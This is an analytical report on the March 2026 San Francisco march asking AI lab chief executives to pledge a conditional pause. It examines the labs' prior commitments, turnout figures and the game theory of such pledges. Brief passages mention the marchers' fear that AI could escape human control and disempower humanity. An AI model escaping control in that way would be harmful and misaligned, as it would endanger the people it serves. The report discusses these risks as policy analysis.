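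The complaint was somewhat ironic, because Anthropic had given up a promise to pause alone, which the marchers were not asking for. Karnofsky was closer to them on what they did ask for than the invitation might suggest. He wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative, but he did not believe that it was one. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity, so the race was not a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would prefer to stop. That is a reason to doubt that the pledge's condition will ever be met, but it gives a company little reason to refuse to make the pledge.

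### OpenAI's charter

In 2018, when OpenAI was still a small research organization, it published a charter expressing concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

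The organizers summarized this as a commitment to stop competing "if another lab is closer to AGI". They left out the hardest part of the condition, which is that the rival must also share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. The charter names nobody but OpenAI to judge whether a rival does. To stop competing with Anthropic, for example, Altman would have to conclude that it was likely to build AGI and could be trusted with it.

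The clause also would not slow anything down by itself. OpenAI would stop racing against the leading project and commit its own staff and money to that project, and the combined effort might well reach AGI sooner. The clause was meant to remove the pressure to cut corners, which is one aim of a pause, but the charter never proposed that everybody stop. It also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over how the technology affected society.

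The clause was in force when the marchers cited it. It was still on OpenAI's website in late June, although Euronews (2026) had reported in April that the company's new statement of principles left it out. OpenAI seems never to have applied it.

The charge that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments is broader. The best-known evidence for it is that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. This is also the weakest evidence, because a mission statement commits a company to very little and OpenAI's charter still has a section on safety. In February 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the wording in OpenAI's tax filings over the years. The 2024 version is one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it doesn't mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connected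 the loss of "safely" with the company's change to a for-profit structure.

Two other changes mattered more. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from 2023, had presented the charter clause as one way the company kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' earnings, which gave the company less reason to take a catastrophic risk for profit. OpenAI gave up that cap in its 2025 restructuring. In April 2025 it had also revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, and reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is very close to the exit in Anthropic's footnote. So the marchers were right about OpenAI, though the invitation gave no examples.

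### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Both men spoke about slowing down at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026. Emily Chang, a Bloomberg journalist, asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought he would. He explained that he had long hoped scientists would take the final steps toward AGI together, in something like an international laboratory. But he said this would need international cooperation, which was difficult at the moment. Action by one company, one country or even the whole of the West would be no use, he said, unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

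The invitation fairly described Hassabis as "open to a conditional pause". Trazzi went further, writing that Hassabis had agreed "that he would pause". But Chang had only asked what Hassabis would advocate, whereas the hunger strikers had wanted to hear what DeepMind would do. Hassabis could favor a pause without committing DeepMind to one, particularly because Google owns the company. Still, he had publicly accepted the principle, on a condition as broad as the one in the organizers' demand.

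Amodei was less encouraging than the invitation suggests. On a panel with Hassabis, he said that he too would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to reach. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

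The organizers quoted the hopeful part of this argument and left out the obstacle. The omission matters because Amodei's condition was much harder to meet than it sounds. It required that only he and Hassabis be left, which ruled out OpenAI, xAI and Meta as well as China. He said the two of them could settle the matter between themselves, but not that they would pause. According to Semafor, both chief executives had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

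Their remarks narrow the disagreement with the marchers. Neither man defended the speed of the race as good in itself, and both attributed it to other people's behavior. Amodei also said that a way to enforce an agreement was missing. The pledge would not provide one, but a chief executive could make the pledge before anyone had worked out how to enforce it.

### Musk's record

The invitation cited no earlier statement by Musk, though he was the only one of the three executives whose companies were on the route to have signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He did not expect the letter to work. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. In August 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, even though it would have applied to his company.

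Musk's reasoning in 2023 was much like Amodei's in 2026. Both said they would prefer to go slower, and both ran a lab because they did not believe others would slow down. But the letter asked every lab to stop at once. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter came out and had not yet announced it, and nobody could tell from his signature what xAI would do if the others stopped. By the time of the march, xAI was a large company, and Musk could have said what it would do.

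### The statements side by side

None of these statements was legally binding. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and covers its duties under California law and other laws in separate documents.

| Company | Statement | Date | Condition attached | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay releases (RSP version 1.0) | September 2023 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities; exception for an extreme emergency | A company commitment, which the board could revise; withdrawn in February 2026 |
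| Anthropic | Delay development (RSP version 3.0, appendix) | February 2026 | A clear lead at the new research threshold, or competitors there with stronger safety measures | A company commitment, which the board can revise |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Could work something out with Hassabis | January 2026 | No other serious competitors, including in China | No, a remark on a panel |
| OpenAI | Stop competing with another project and assist it (charter) | 2018 | The project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI | A company commitment; OpenAI judges when it applies |
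| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Would advocate a pause | January 2026 | Every other company and country pauses too | No, an answer in an interview |
| xAI (Musk) | Signed the call for a pause of at least six months | March 2023 | None for the call itself; it was addressed to all labs | No, and he signed before announcing xAI |

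## The march of March 21: route, speakers and turnout

On March 21 the marchers went to three offices to ask for a plain promise to halt if everyone else did, which none of these statements had given. According to the final event page from Stop The AI Race, people would gather at noon outside Anthropic, at 500 Howard Street, for speeches starting at 1:00. At 1:30 they would walk south to OpenAI's headquarters at 1455 Third Street in Mission Bay for more speeches at 2:15. They would then head west to xAI's office at 3180 18th Street, in the Mission District, for short speeches at 3:30, and reach Dolores Park at 4:00.

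That made 75 minutes of speeches and 105 minutes of walking. The schedule on Stop The AI Race's earlier page, from when only 38 people had signed up, included no speeches, and everyone was to be eating in the park by 3 p.m.

The march seems to have gone as planned. Campbell, reporting for the local television station ABC7, wrote that the protesters began at Anthropic and moved on to the other two offices. David Krueger, a computer science professor who spoke that afternoon, wrote two weeks later in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that the streets were fairly empty because it was a Saturday, but drivers honked and people cheered. About fifty marchers were with him in Dolores Park at the end.

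Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the marchers as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. Some of their signs used references that would have puzzled a passerby. "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER" adapts a duelist's curse from the novel *Dune* to the chips that train AI models. On another sign, a marcher demanded a pause from anyone who was not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", the phrase OpenAI's board used in 2023 when it briefly fired Altman.

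The accounts of the march mention no arrests, no trouble with the police and no contact with employees of the three companies. Saturday was an odd choice, given that Michaël Trazzi had argued during the hunger strikes that Anthropic was a good target because so many of its employees cared about safety. A weekday might not have led to much more contact, though. At a protest outside OpenAI on Tuesday, March 3, people who appeared to be employees walked in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

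### The speeches

Two days before the march, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that Nate Soares, Krueger and Will Fithian would take part. In July he referred to all three as speakers "from last time". Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, also spoke, according to Transformer.

Krueger thought Fithian's speech was the best. Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, had come from his son's birthday party. He was visibly moved as he talked about the prospect of his children having no future. He imagined telling his son, years later, about the adults who had protested so that the boy could grow up. A speech like this is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that AI could kill people's children, but by Krueger's account most of the marchers were already convinced.

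Krueger spoke about what he called the lie that AI is inevitable. A man's shouting threw him off a little as he began. He had made a fuller version of the argument in testimony to Canada's parliament, which openparliament.ca published. He said there that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted, and that Americans' main argument against stopping is that China would then build it. He called this argument false. He said governments could get rid of the advanced chips that AI needs and the factories that make them, and that the supply chain for those chips is fortunately very concentrated.

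This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a halt is physically impossible. But the labs mostly doubt that governments would agree to one, and a concentrated supply chain helps less with that, because the countries with the most chips would have to give up an advantage.

Soares was probably the best-known speaker. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) summarizes the book as arguing that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Soares had been making this case in public all month. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he opened a March 11 talk at the Harvard Science Center with a thought experiment. In it, mad scientists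 announce that they are breeding extremely intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons. Soares said that one might laugh at first but should probably start to worry when the scientists show some progress.

The comparison works well against people who want proof of danger before they object, but less well against people who expect AI to be easier to direct than a crab. They would say that engineers train models to be useful, and nobody has trained a crab that way. In the thought experiment, Soares assumes that this training fails in very capable systems, but he would have to show it.

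### What each group wanted

Trazzi had announced a coalition of Soares from MIRI, Krueger from a new nonprofit called Evitable, and representatives of PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First. They agreed on the march's demand to the chief executives, but it was much less than some of them wanted, and others had not been campaigning for it.

MIRI, Evitable and PauseAI all want governments to agree internationally to stop developing the most powerful AI, and they differ more in their methods than in their goals. MIRI is the oldest of the three. For many years its leaders considered persuading the public a distraction, and they took it up only recently. In February, Soares and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

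Krueger, who addressed the crowd, founded Evitable to reach people who don't think of themselves as activists. In its appeal for donations, Evitable argued for an indefinite pause and said this would be feasible without mass surveillance, for instance if countries agreed to get rid of advanced AI chips. It hoped to turn the 2026 midterm elections into a vote on whether to keep developing frontier AI. Krueger also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it, so the heads of two of the three companies targeted by the march, Anthropic and OpenAI, had endorsed his central claim.

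PauseAI was founded in 2023 and has members in more than 14 countries. Its American branch lobbies for a treaty. Felix De Simone writes in *A future worth fighting for* that the branch held a rally of close to 100 people at the Capitol in April, three weeks after the march, while volunteers from 18 states met their members of Congress.

QuitGPT has quite different aims. Its organizers urge people to boycott ChatGPT by canceling their subscriptions because of political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the company's government contracts, as TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* explained. An organizer interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine* said the boycott would end once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the industry's political committees, and the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous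 weapons. The organizer added, "We are not an anti-AI movement." OpenAI could meet all of these conditions and still train larger models at full speed.

The March 21 march began in the afternoon outside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At an earlier protest at OpenAI, which QuitGPT organized on March 3, most of the people Platformer spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal Claude users.

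Humans First, then a new advocacy group, describes itself as nonpartisan and tries to bring together Trump supporters and people on the left. It has a separate head of coalition for the left, Alex McCoy. Spitfire News covered a town hall the group held for more than fifty New Yorkers in a church on the Upper West Side. In May, more than 60 of the president's allies asked him in a letter from the group to have the government vet powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Vetting would slow a lab down only if its models failed or the checks took a long time.

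Stop AI was not on Trazzi's list, although its name is easily confused with his group's. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI, as TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* noted, and models itself on the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, according to Techdirt. SFist (2026) distinguished the two groups in a preview the day before the march, but illustrated it with one of Stop AI's photographs.

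Guido Reichstadter, the group's former co-founder, did march, so he and Elmore supported the same demand that day despite their earlier falling-out.

The marchers were a less varied group than the coalition's formal membership. Krueger thought most of them shared the outlook of Soares's book and saw a serious chance that AI would escape human control and wipe out humanity. He was still impressed, because most of them had stayed away from earlier protests by PauseAI and others. He wasn't sure why they had come this time but guessed that timing and branding helped.

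### Counting the crowd

Published figures for the turnout run from "dozens" to "hundreds", and several of them do not count people in the street at all.

The most exact figure comes from Stop The AI Race's final event page, which lists 189 people as having gone. The earlier page listed 38 as "going", and the later figure is almost certainly the same running total of registrations, relabeled once the date had passed, rather than a headcount. Trazzi's forecast of about 140, two days before the march, probably came from the same total, since he linked to the page beside it. Registrations can overstate turnout because some people who register for a free event stay home, but they can also understate it because people bring friends who never signed up. The organizers encouraged this ("Bring a sign. Bring a friend.") and also took anonymous registrations on a second website.

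Two people who were there estimated the turnout. Trazzi put it at 200. Futurism and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) both wrote "nearly 200", but they also drew on Trazzi's posts and may well have taken the number from him, so the three figures can't be treated as independent. Krueger wrote that he was in the park with about fifty others from the march, "along with another hundred or so others", which is ambiguous but most likely means that about 150 people marched. His lower number is more believable because he had as much reason as Trazzi to want a big crowd.

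Campbell wrote that "dozens" gathered outside Anthropic. This need not contradict the higher estimates, since "dozens" can also describe 150 people. The speeches did not begin until one, so a camera crew that came at noon would have seen only the first arrivals. Transformer was even more cautious, putting the crowd at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred" and adding that it would have fitted comfortably into a couple of cars on BART, the local rail system.

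Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), from New Delhi, also puts the turnout at "dozens". The same day, the Indian news app Inshorts ran a summary by Mudgal (2026), *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US*, which linked to Republic World for the full story. Mudgal gave no other source, so this "hundreds" is weak evidence of the turnout.

Probably between 150 and 200 people took part at some point, so the usual figure of about 200 is plausible but on the high side. The crowd at any one moment may have been smaller. If Krueger's numbers are right, about two thirds of the marchers had left or were elsewhere in the park by the time he sat down.

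The organizers had handed out flyers and promoted the march widely, but Krueger had the impression that virtually everyone had come because they knew someone else who was coming. He compared it to getting people to see your band at the local bar. Turnout of this kind mostly reflects how many friends the organizers have and how willing those friends are to spend a Saturday marching, so even a perfect count would be weak evidence of how San Franciscans felt. Krueger noticed hundreds of people in Dolores Park who had nothing to do with the march, far more than had joined it, and wondered how many of them might come next time.

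### The record

On March 19, before the march, Trazzi wrote that it was "shaping to be the biggest US AI Safety protest to date". Afterwards he posted that it had been "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". Futurism quoted the post but attributed the claim to him and did not state it as fact. Krueger made the same claim in the title of his essay, but added in a footnote that he meant AI safety specifically. He imagined that people who opposed AI for other reasons, or opposed related things such as data centers, had held larger protests.

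The claim is probably true with that restriction. PauseAI had been protesting in San Francisco since 2023, but Krueger remembered that the people most worried about extinction had mostly not turned up. The QuitGPT protest on March 3 drew about three dozen people and focused mainly on surveillance and weapons, though Krueger also spoke there and warned that AI "will kill everybody". None of these protests drew close to 150 people. So few people had ever attended a protest of this kind in the United States that the record was not hard to break.

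If any protest against the AI industry counts, the claim is doubtful. Platformer reported that 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital against data centers in February, which equals the highest reliable turnout figure for San Francisco. Far more Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, and their demands included limits on the use of AI, although they also had other grievances and extinction was not among them.

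Trazzi also had to restrict the claim to the United States, because a larger march had taken place in London on February 28. It passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026), one of the organizers, counted more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers made a similar demand to the one in San Francisco, asking the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause as a first step toward binding international regulation.

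London's figures vary even more than San Francisco's, for similar reasons. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak. It also reported a figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march, from Pull the Plug, the other main organizer. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the crowd at 100 at the warm-up rally before the march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which no other account supports. The peak estimate of 300 is the most comparable to San Francisco's figures, and is 50% higher than Trazzi's 200.

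The London organizers had addressed a wider range of concerns. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harms of existing AI products, and the marchers who spoke to Transformer brought up data centers, water use and the future of illustrators as well as extinction. PauseAI's previous London protest, the summer before, had drawn only a few dozen people. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had filled the headlines that week, might also explain the growth, although the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it.

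McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technology workers in San Francisco would not draw hundreds of protesters. The March 21 march may have held the American turnout record for less than four months. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds of people at the next big San Francisco march, on July 11, for which Trazzi had assembled 13 groups.

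## What the pledge says and how its logic works

Groups that agreed on little else could march together on March 21 because the organizers had reduced their demand to one sentence. On its event page, Stop The AI Race asked every chief executive to promise publicly to pause if all the other labs did the same. Robin Sloan, a writer who joined the next big march in July, quoted a fuller version in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), with the condition that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan went because the demand was clear and a chief executive could conceivably meet it. He would not have joined a march against AI in general.

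A sentence that fits on a banner can't define its terms, though, and much of the promise's value depends on how people read them.

### What would stop

The chief executive would make the promise publicly. The organizers did not ask for a contract or a board vote, so a chief executive who broke the promise would risk little beyond his reputation.

The labs would stop developing frontier models. The event pages don't define this, but given how labs make these models, it most naturally means new training runs for models larger or more general than the existing ones. In July Trazzi asked the labs to stop developing "more powerful models", which fits that reading. Labs could still sell their existing models, build narrow AI (systems for a single job, such as forecasting hurricanes) and study alignment. Sloan stressed that nobody was asking for a ban on language models. He repeated a point that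 Jack Clark of Anthropic often makes, that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb today's models even if development stopped at once.

The pledge's limits are less clear. A lab can make a model more capable without making it larger, for instance through more trial-and-error training. A promise not to train larger models would allow this, but a promise not to develop more powerful ones would not. Alignment research is also hard to separate from work on capabilities, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. In mid-2026, Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argued in *AI pause* for an early halt. One reader complained that the discussion had not defined a pause. It might mean a ban on training runs above a certain size, a moratorium on data centers, or no further gains on a programming test, and each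 would stop different work.

### Who counts, who decides and when it ends

If "every other lab" included every startup, any one of them could block the pause. Limiting the condition to "major" labs avoids that problem but requires a list of which labs count. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a similar pledge by the labs' employees, lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

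A commenter on that proposal used benchmark scores to estimate that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's cooperation. By the same reasoning, any lab five months behind would catch up with the paused leaders in about five months, so the others could leave it out of a three-month pause but not a one-year pause. Which labs count as major therefore depends on how long the pause lasts, and the organizers did not settle either question.

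On an earlier version of the event page, Stop The AI Race wanted independent auditors to check that the other companies had credibly stopped. The final page mentions neither auditors nor credibility. Without auditors, each chief executive would decide for himself whether his rivals had stopped, and one who wanted to continue could always say he was not yet convinced.

The organizers also did not say what would end the pause. PauseAI (2024) wanted a halt to last until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the organizers cite, provides for a halt that could last decades, on the grounds that today's training methods do not produce AI that people could trust with the power to disempower them. A chief executive might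 well agree to a six-month pause but refuse a thirty-year one. Leaving the end open helped the organizers gather a crowd, because people who wanted a short pause could march beside Guido Reichstadter, who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence.

### Two labs and four outcomes

An example shows what the pledge would change. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race, and each outcome gets a score for how good it is for each lab. The scores are arbitrary, but they reflect how the labs describe their position.

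| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each. They would get 3 each if both paused, but a lab that pauses alone falls from 1 to 0.

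Now suppose the labs can sign a binding conditional pledge, and somebody checks that they keep it. Then no lab can end up pausing while the other races. Each lab gets 3 if both sign, but if either refuses, neither pauses and each gets 1. Signing therefore carries no risk of being left behind and may gain a lab two points.

Real inspectors miss some violations. Let *d* be the probability that they catch a lab racing in secret, and suppose that both labs race after one is caught. The cheating lab gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it is caught, for an average of 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. An honest lab gets 3. Cheating has no advantage once *d* reaches 1/3, so the pause would hold even if inspectors missed two out of three violations.

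That figure depends on the scores chosen. If racing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch 78 percent of cheats (7/9). The prize may well be large. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on the AI narrative. The example also assumes that a cheating lab loses its whole lead when inspectors catch it. If a lab caught late keeps enough of its lead to score 2, inspectors need to catch half of all cheats under the original scores.

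### When the obstacle is trust

Suppose instead that racing while the other lab pauses is worth 2, not 4. A lab might see it that way if it thought the winning system could escape its control. Lab A now does better by pausing if B pauses (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). Neither lab would want to cheat on a joint pause, even if cheating were undetectable.

Both labs could still keep racing if each doubts that the other will pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from pausing and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should pause only if *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will stay.

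In a stag hunt, a public promise can help even without inspectors, because it may raise each lab's estimate of *p* above one half. But the promise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lab that meant to race would also have a reason to make it: if its rival paused, it would get 2 instead of 1. PauseAI has argued that "a pause is impossible" is a self-fulfilling belief, since it is a major reason no one tries. That holds if trust is the obstacle, but with the first set of scores, the labs would race even if they all thought a pause was possible.

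Grace thinks people assume the first kind of game too quickly. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), published twelve days after the march, she distinguished what the labs are doing from what would be in their interest. She imagined chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their effort is no evidence that playing chess benefits them. She also imagined cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get one first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

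Grace is right that the existence of a race doesn't prove that racing pays. But labs act on what they expect to gain, and one lab that wrongly expects a large payoff is enough to keep the others from pausing. Holden Karnofsky's view that some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity is a claim about what those companies believe, and it could be correct even if they are wrong about the payoff.

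Some slowing may also benefit a lab regardless of what its rivals do. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argued that moving resources into alignment would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", all of which he thought were badly underinvesting in it.

### Grace's case that coordination could be easy

Five days after the Trojan horse article, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) what exactly makes a joint pause so difficult. She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei are among the people who say AI endangers humanity yet feel forced to race. If the four talked and decided they wanted to pause together, she asked, would it really not happen? Could they not win over the other people they needed, or work out the checks?

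She accepted that China's leader was one of those people, but wanted to know the specific obstacle. Perhaps none of them had his phone number, he was beyond reason, or they had nothing he wanted. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances, but she did not feel that they were "bringing their A game".

Grace asked questions here but offered no plan. The questions are useful because they shift the burden of proof. Anyone who calls coordination impossible should be able to name the step that fails. Her argument is weakest where it assumes that all four want a pause. Getting them to want one at the same time may be the hard part, since they have investors to answer to and little trust in each other. She is also much more persuasive about the executives than about the Chinese government, whose interests she barely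 discusses.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, is more cautious. It is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country, and more so about international restraint, but does not rule out an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. On that view, the four executives could not bring about a lasting pause by themselves, but they could still say that they wanted one.

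### How the pause would start

If two labs each promise "I will pause if you pause" and both keep training, neither has broken its promise. The promises rule out only the case where one lab pauses and the other keeps training. Even if every lab made the pledge sincerely, they could all keep training indefinitely without breaking it.

The short version of the pledge is ambiguous about what the other labs must do. The organizers asked each chief executive to commit to pausing if every other lab "does the same", which could mean either pausing or making the commitment. Their question to the three executives used the first, less helpful meaning: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?"

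A commenter on *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, an appeal to join the July march, preferred the other reading and called it a "self-ratifying commitment". Each lab would promise to stop developing more powerful AI "once every major AI lab commits to this policy". The pause would start when the last lab signed, so no lab would have to pause first. Trazzi seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Campbell that once everyone agreed, the pause could be enforced. The labs could also agree on a calendar date, which would let them finish or abandon training runs in an orderly way.

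### Pauses that start with a test result

A dangerous test result could start the pause instead, as Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Labs would test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models and publish no related research. The other labs would hear of the failure and do the same. The developer would then secure the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the models met a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggested setting higher than the one that had started the pause.

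This scheme sets when a pause starts, what it covers and when it ends, all of which the marchers left open. However, Alaga and Schuett did not say where the thresholds should lie or which models count as similar. Under their scheme, no lab would have to pause until a model failed a test, whereas a lab that had made the marchers' pledge would have to pause when its rivals did, even if no test had found any danger.

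The two researchers compared four ways of running it:

- labs pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- labs sign a contract with each other;
- one auditor tests every lab's models and tells all of them when to stop;
- governments require it by law.

Alaga and Schuett found the single auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would work well and what labs might accept. They liked the voluntary version least, because labs would have strong reasons to cheat and nobody would check. The marchers' pledge is close to that version unless someone makes it binding. A contract would be stronger, but a lab could still break it and pay the penalty, and some experts worry that an agreement among competitors to stop work would violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett thought labs could probably avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate agreement with a third party.

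Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) applies the idea to single companies. It describes a developer that promises not to release, or even store, a model able to help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction until adequate protections are in place. Keeping that promise would probably mean pausing development as the warning signs appeared. Anthropic's original RSP was a commitment of this type. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI did something similar without its rivals in August 2026, when it stopped one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release.

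Tests can provide a precise trigger, but not necessarily an early one. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, compared waiting for a danger line to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. Alaga and Schuett said that labs running their own tests might, deliberately or not, run them in ways that keep their models below the line. Karnofsky described feeling much the same pressure at Anthropic.

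### One refusal is enough

Because the condition covers every major lab, the chance of meeting it falls quickly as the number of labs grows. If each of five labs independently makes the pledge with probability 0.8, the probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. For the seven labs on the researchers' list, it is 21 percent. For an 80 percent chance that all five agree, each lab would need to be about 96 percent likely to agree.

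The labs would not really decide independently. Trazzi expected each statement to make the next one easier, and if all five labs always decided alike, the chance of getting all five statements would be the full 80 percent. But the last lab to decide would have the most power, because the others would be waiting for it. It could demand concessions or keep training.

Dropping the holdout from the list would save the pause only if that lab were too far behind to catch up during the pause. Otherwise the labs that stopped would again score 0. Public pressure might also persuade the holdout. Alaga and Schuett expected such pressure if several labs had already paused and one had not, but under the marchers' pledge no lab pauses until all agree, so the holdout would look no worse than a lab that was slow to sign. A government could also compel the holdout to pause. Fortune reported in July that the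 labs themselves wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Whether the promise costs anything

Mikhail Samin's objection to the London demand also applies to this pledge. If the US government is the only body that could make the other companies stop, a chief executive could make the pledge, receive praise for it and carry on as before.

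One reply is that a promise that requires no sacrifice is hard to refuse. A chief executive who refused it could no longer blame his rivals for his decision to race, and the public would learn that he had some other reason. In July Trazzi insisted that a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to doing so, a distinction that makes sense if the aim is to find out where each company stands.

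Signing the pledge also becomes a bigger commitment as more labs sign. If the last signature starts the pause, the first lab to sign gives up almost nothing, while the last one stops the whole industry, including itself. This answers the charge that signing never requires a lab to give up anything, but it brings back the problem of the holdout. The labs that signed early would also have the strongest reason to withdraw just before the last signature, as Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause when the thresholds came close.

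The value of an unenforced promise therefore depends on which of the two games the labs are playing. If racing alone has a payoff of 4, each lab gains by breaking its word, and the promise changes nothing until someone can enforce it. If racing alone has a payoff of 2, the promise might be enough to start a pause. Samin's objection is stronger the more the labs are tempted to break their word, and Grace mostly tries to show in these articles that they shouldn't be tempted.

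### Racing in the meantime

A lab that has made the pledge can train at full speed until everyone else agrees. That matters if waiting makes a pause harder, as Dickens (2026) argued in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. More capable AI will be worth more money, so companies will fight harder to keep developing it. AI that is good enough to speed up safety research will probably speed up other AI research more, because progress there is easier to measure. And if one person in a garage can do what used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will find it harder to detect secret projects. Dickens conceded that mass unemployment might turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh these effects.

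In *AI pause*, Grace added that nobody can stop an industry the moment they decide to, so the labs would keep racing into danger while governments and companies set up the pause. She also thought that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again. Some readers doubted this because they suspected that, after the pandemic, people were less willing to accept restrictions a second time. One reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

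The pledge doesn't cause the delay in stopping, because the labs would be racing without it too, and a lab that makes it remains free to stop sooner. The danger is that a chief executive would treat the promise as all he had to do. A deadline would help, because if he promised to pause provided the others agreed by a certain date, he would have to explain himself again when the date passed.

### A pledge for the researchers

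The proposed researchers' pledge bypasses the chief executives. Each employee would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab signed the same statement. Walking away could mean taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The proposal draws partly on the example of biologists who had agreed to halt their own work on mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

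The author would first survey researchers to find out what version they might accept. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect signatures under real names, check where each person worked, and keep the names secret unless every lab reached *N*. Until then it would show only running totals, with labels such as "Org. A" in place of company names.

Unlike the marchers' version, this one specifies that a count of signatures starts the halt, and it tells employees in advance the shortest time the halt could last. Signing would also carry a risk, because anyone who walked out could lose a salary or a job. The author thought the totals would impress governments and the public more than another open letter, even if the labs never reached *N*. If hardly anyone signed, that would also be useful as evidence against letting the industry regulate itself.

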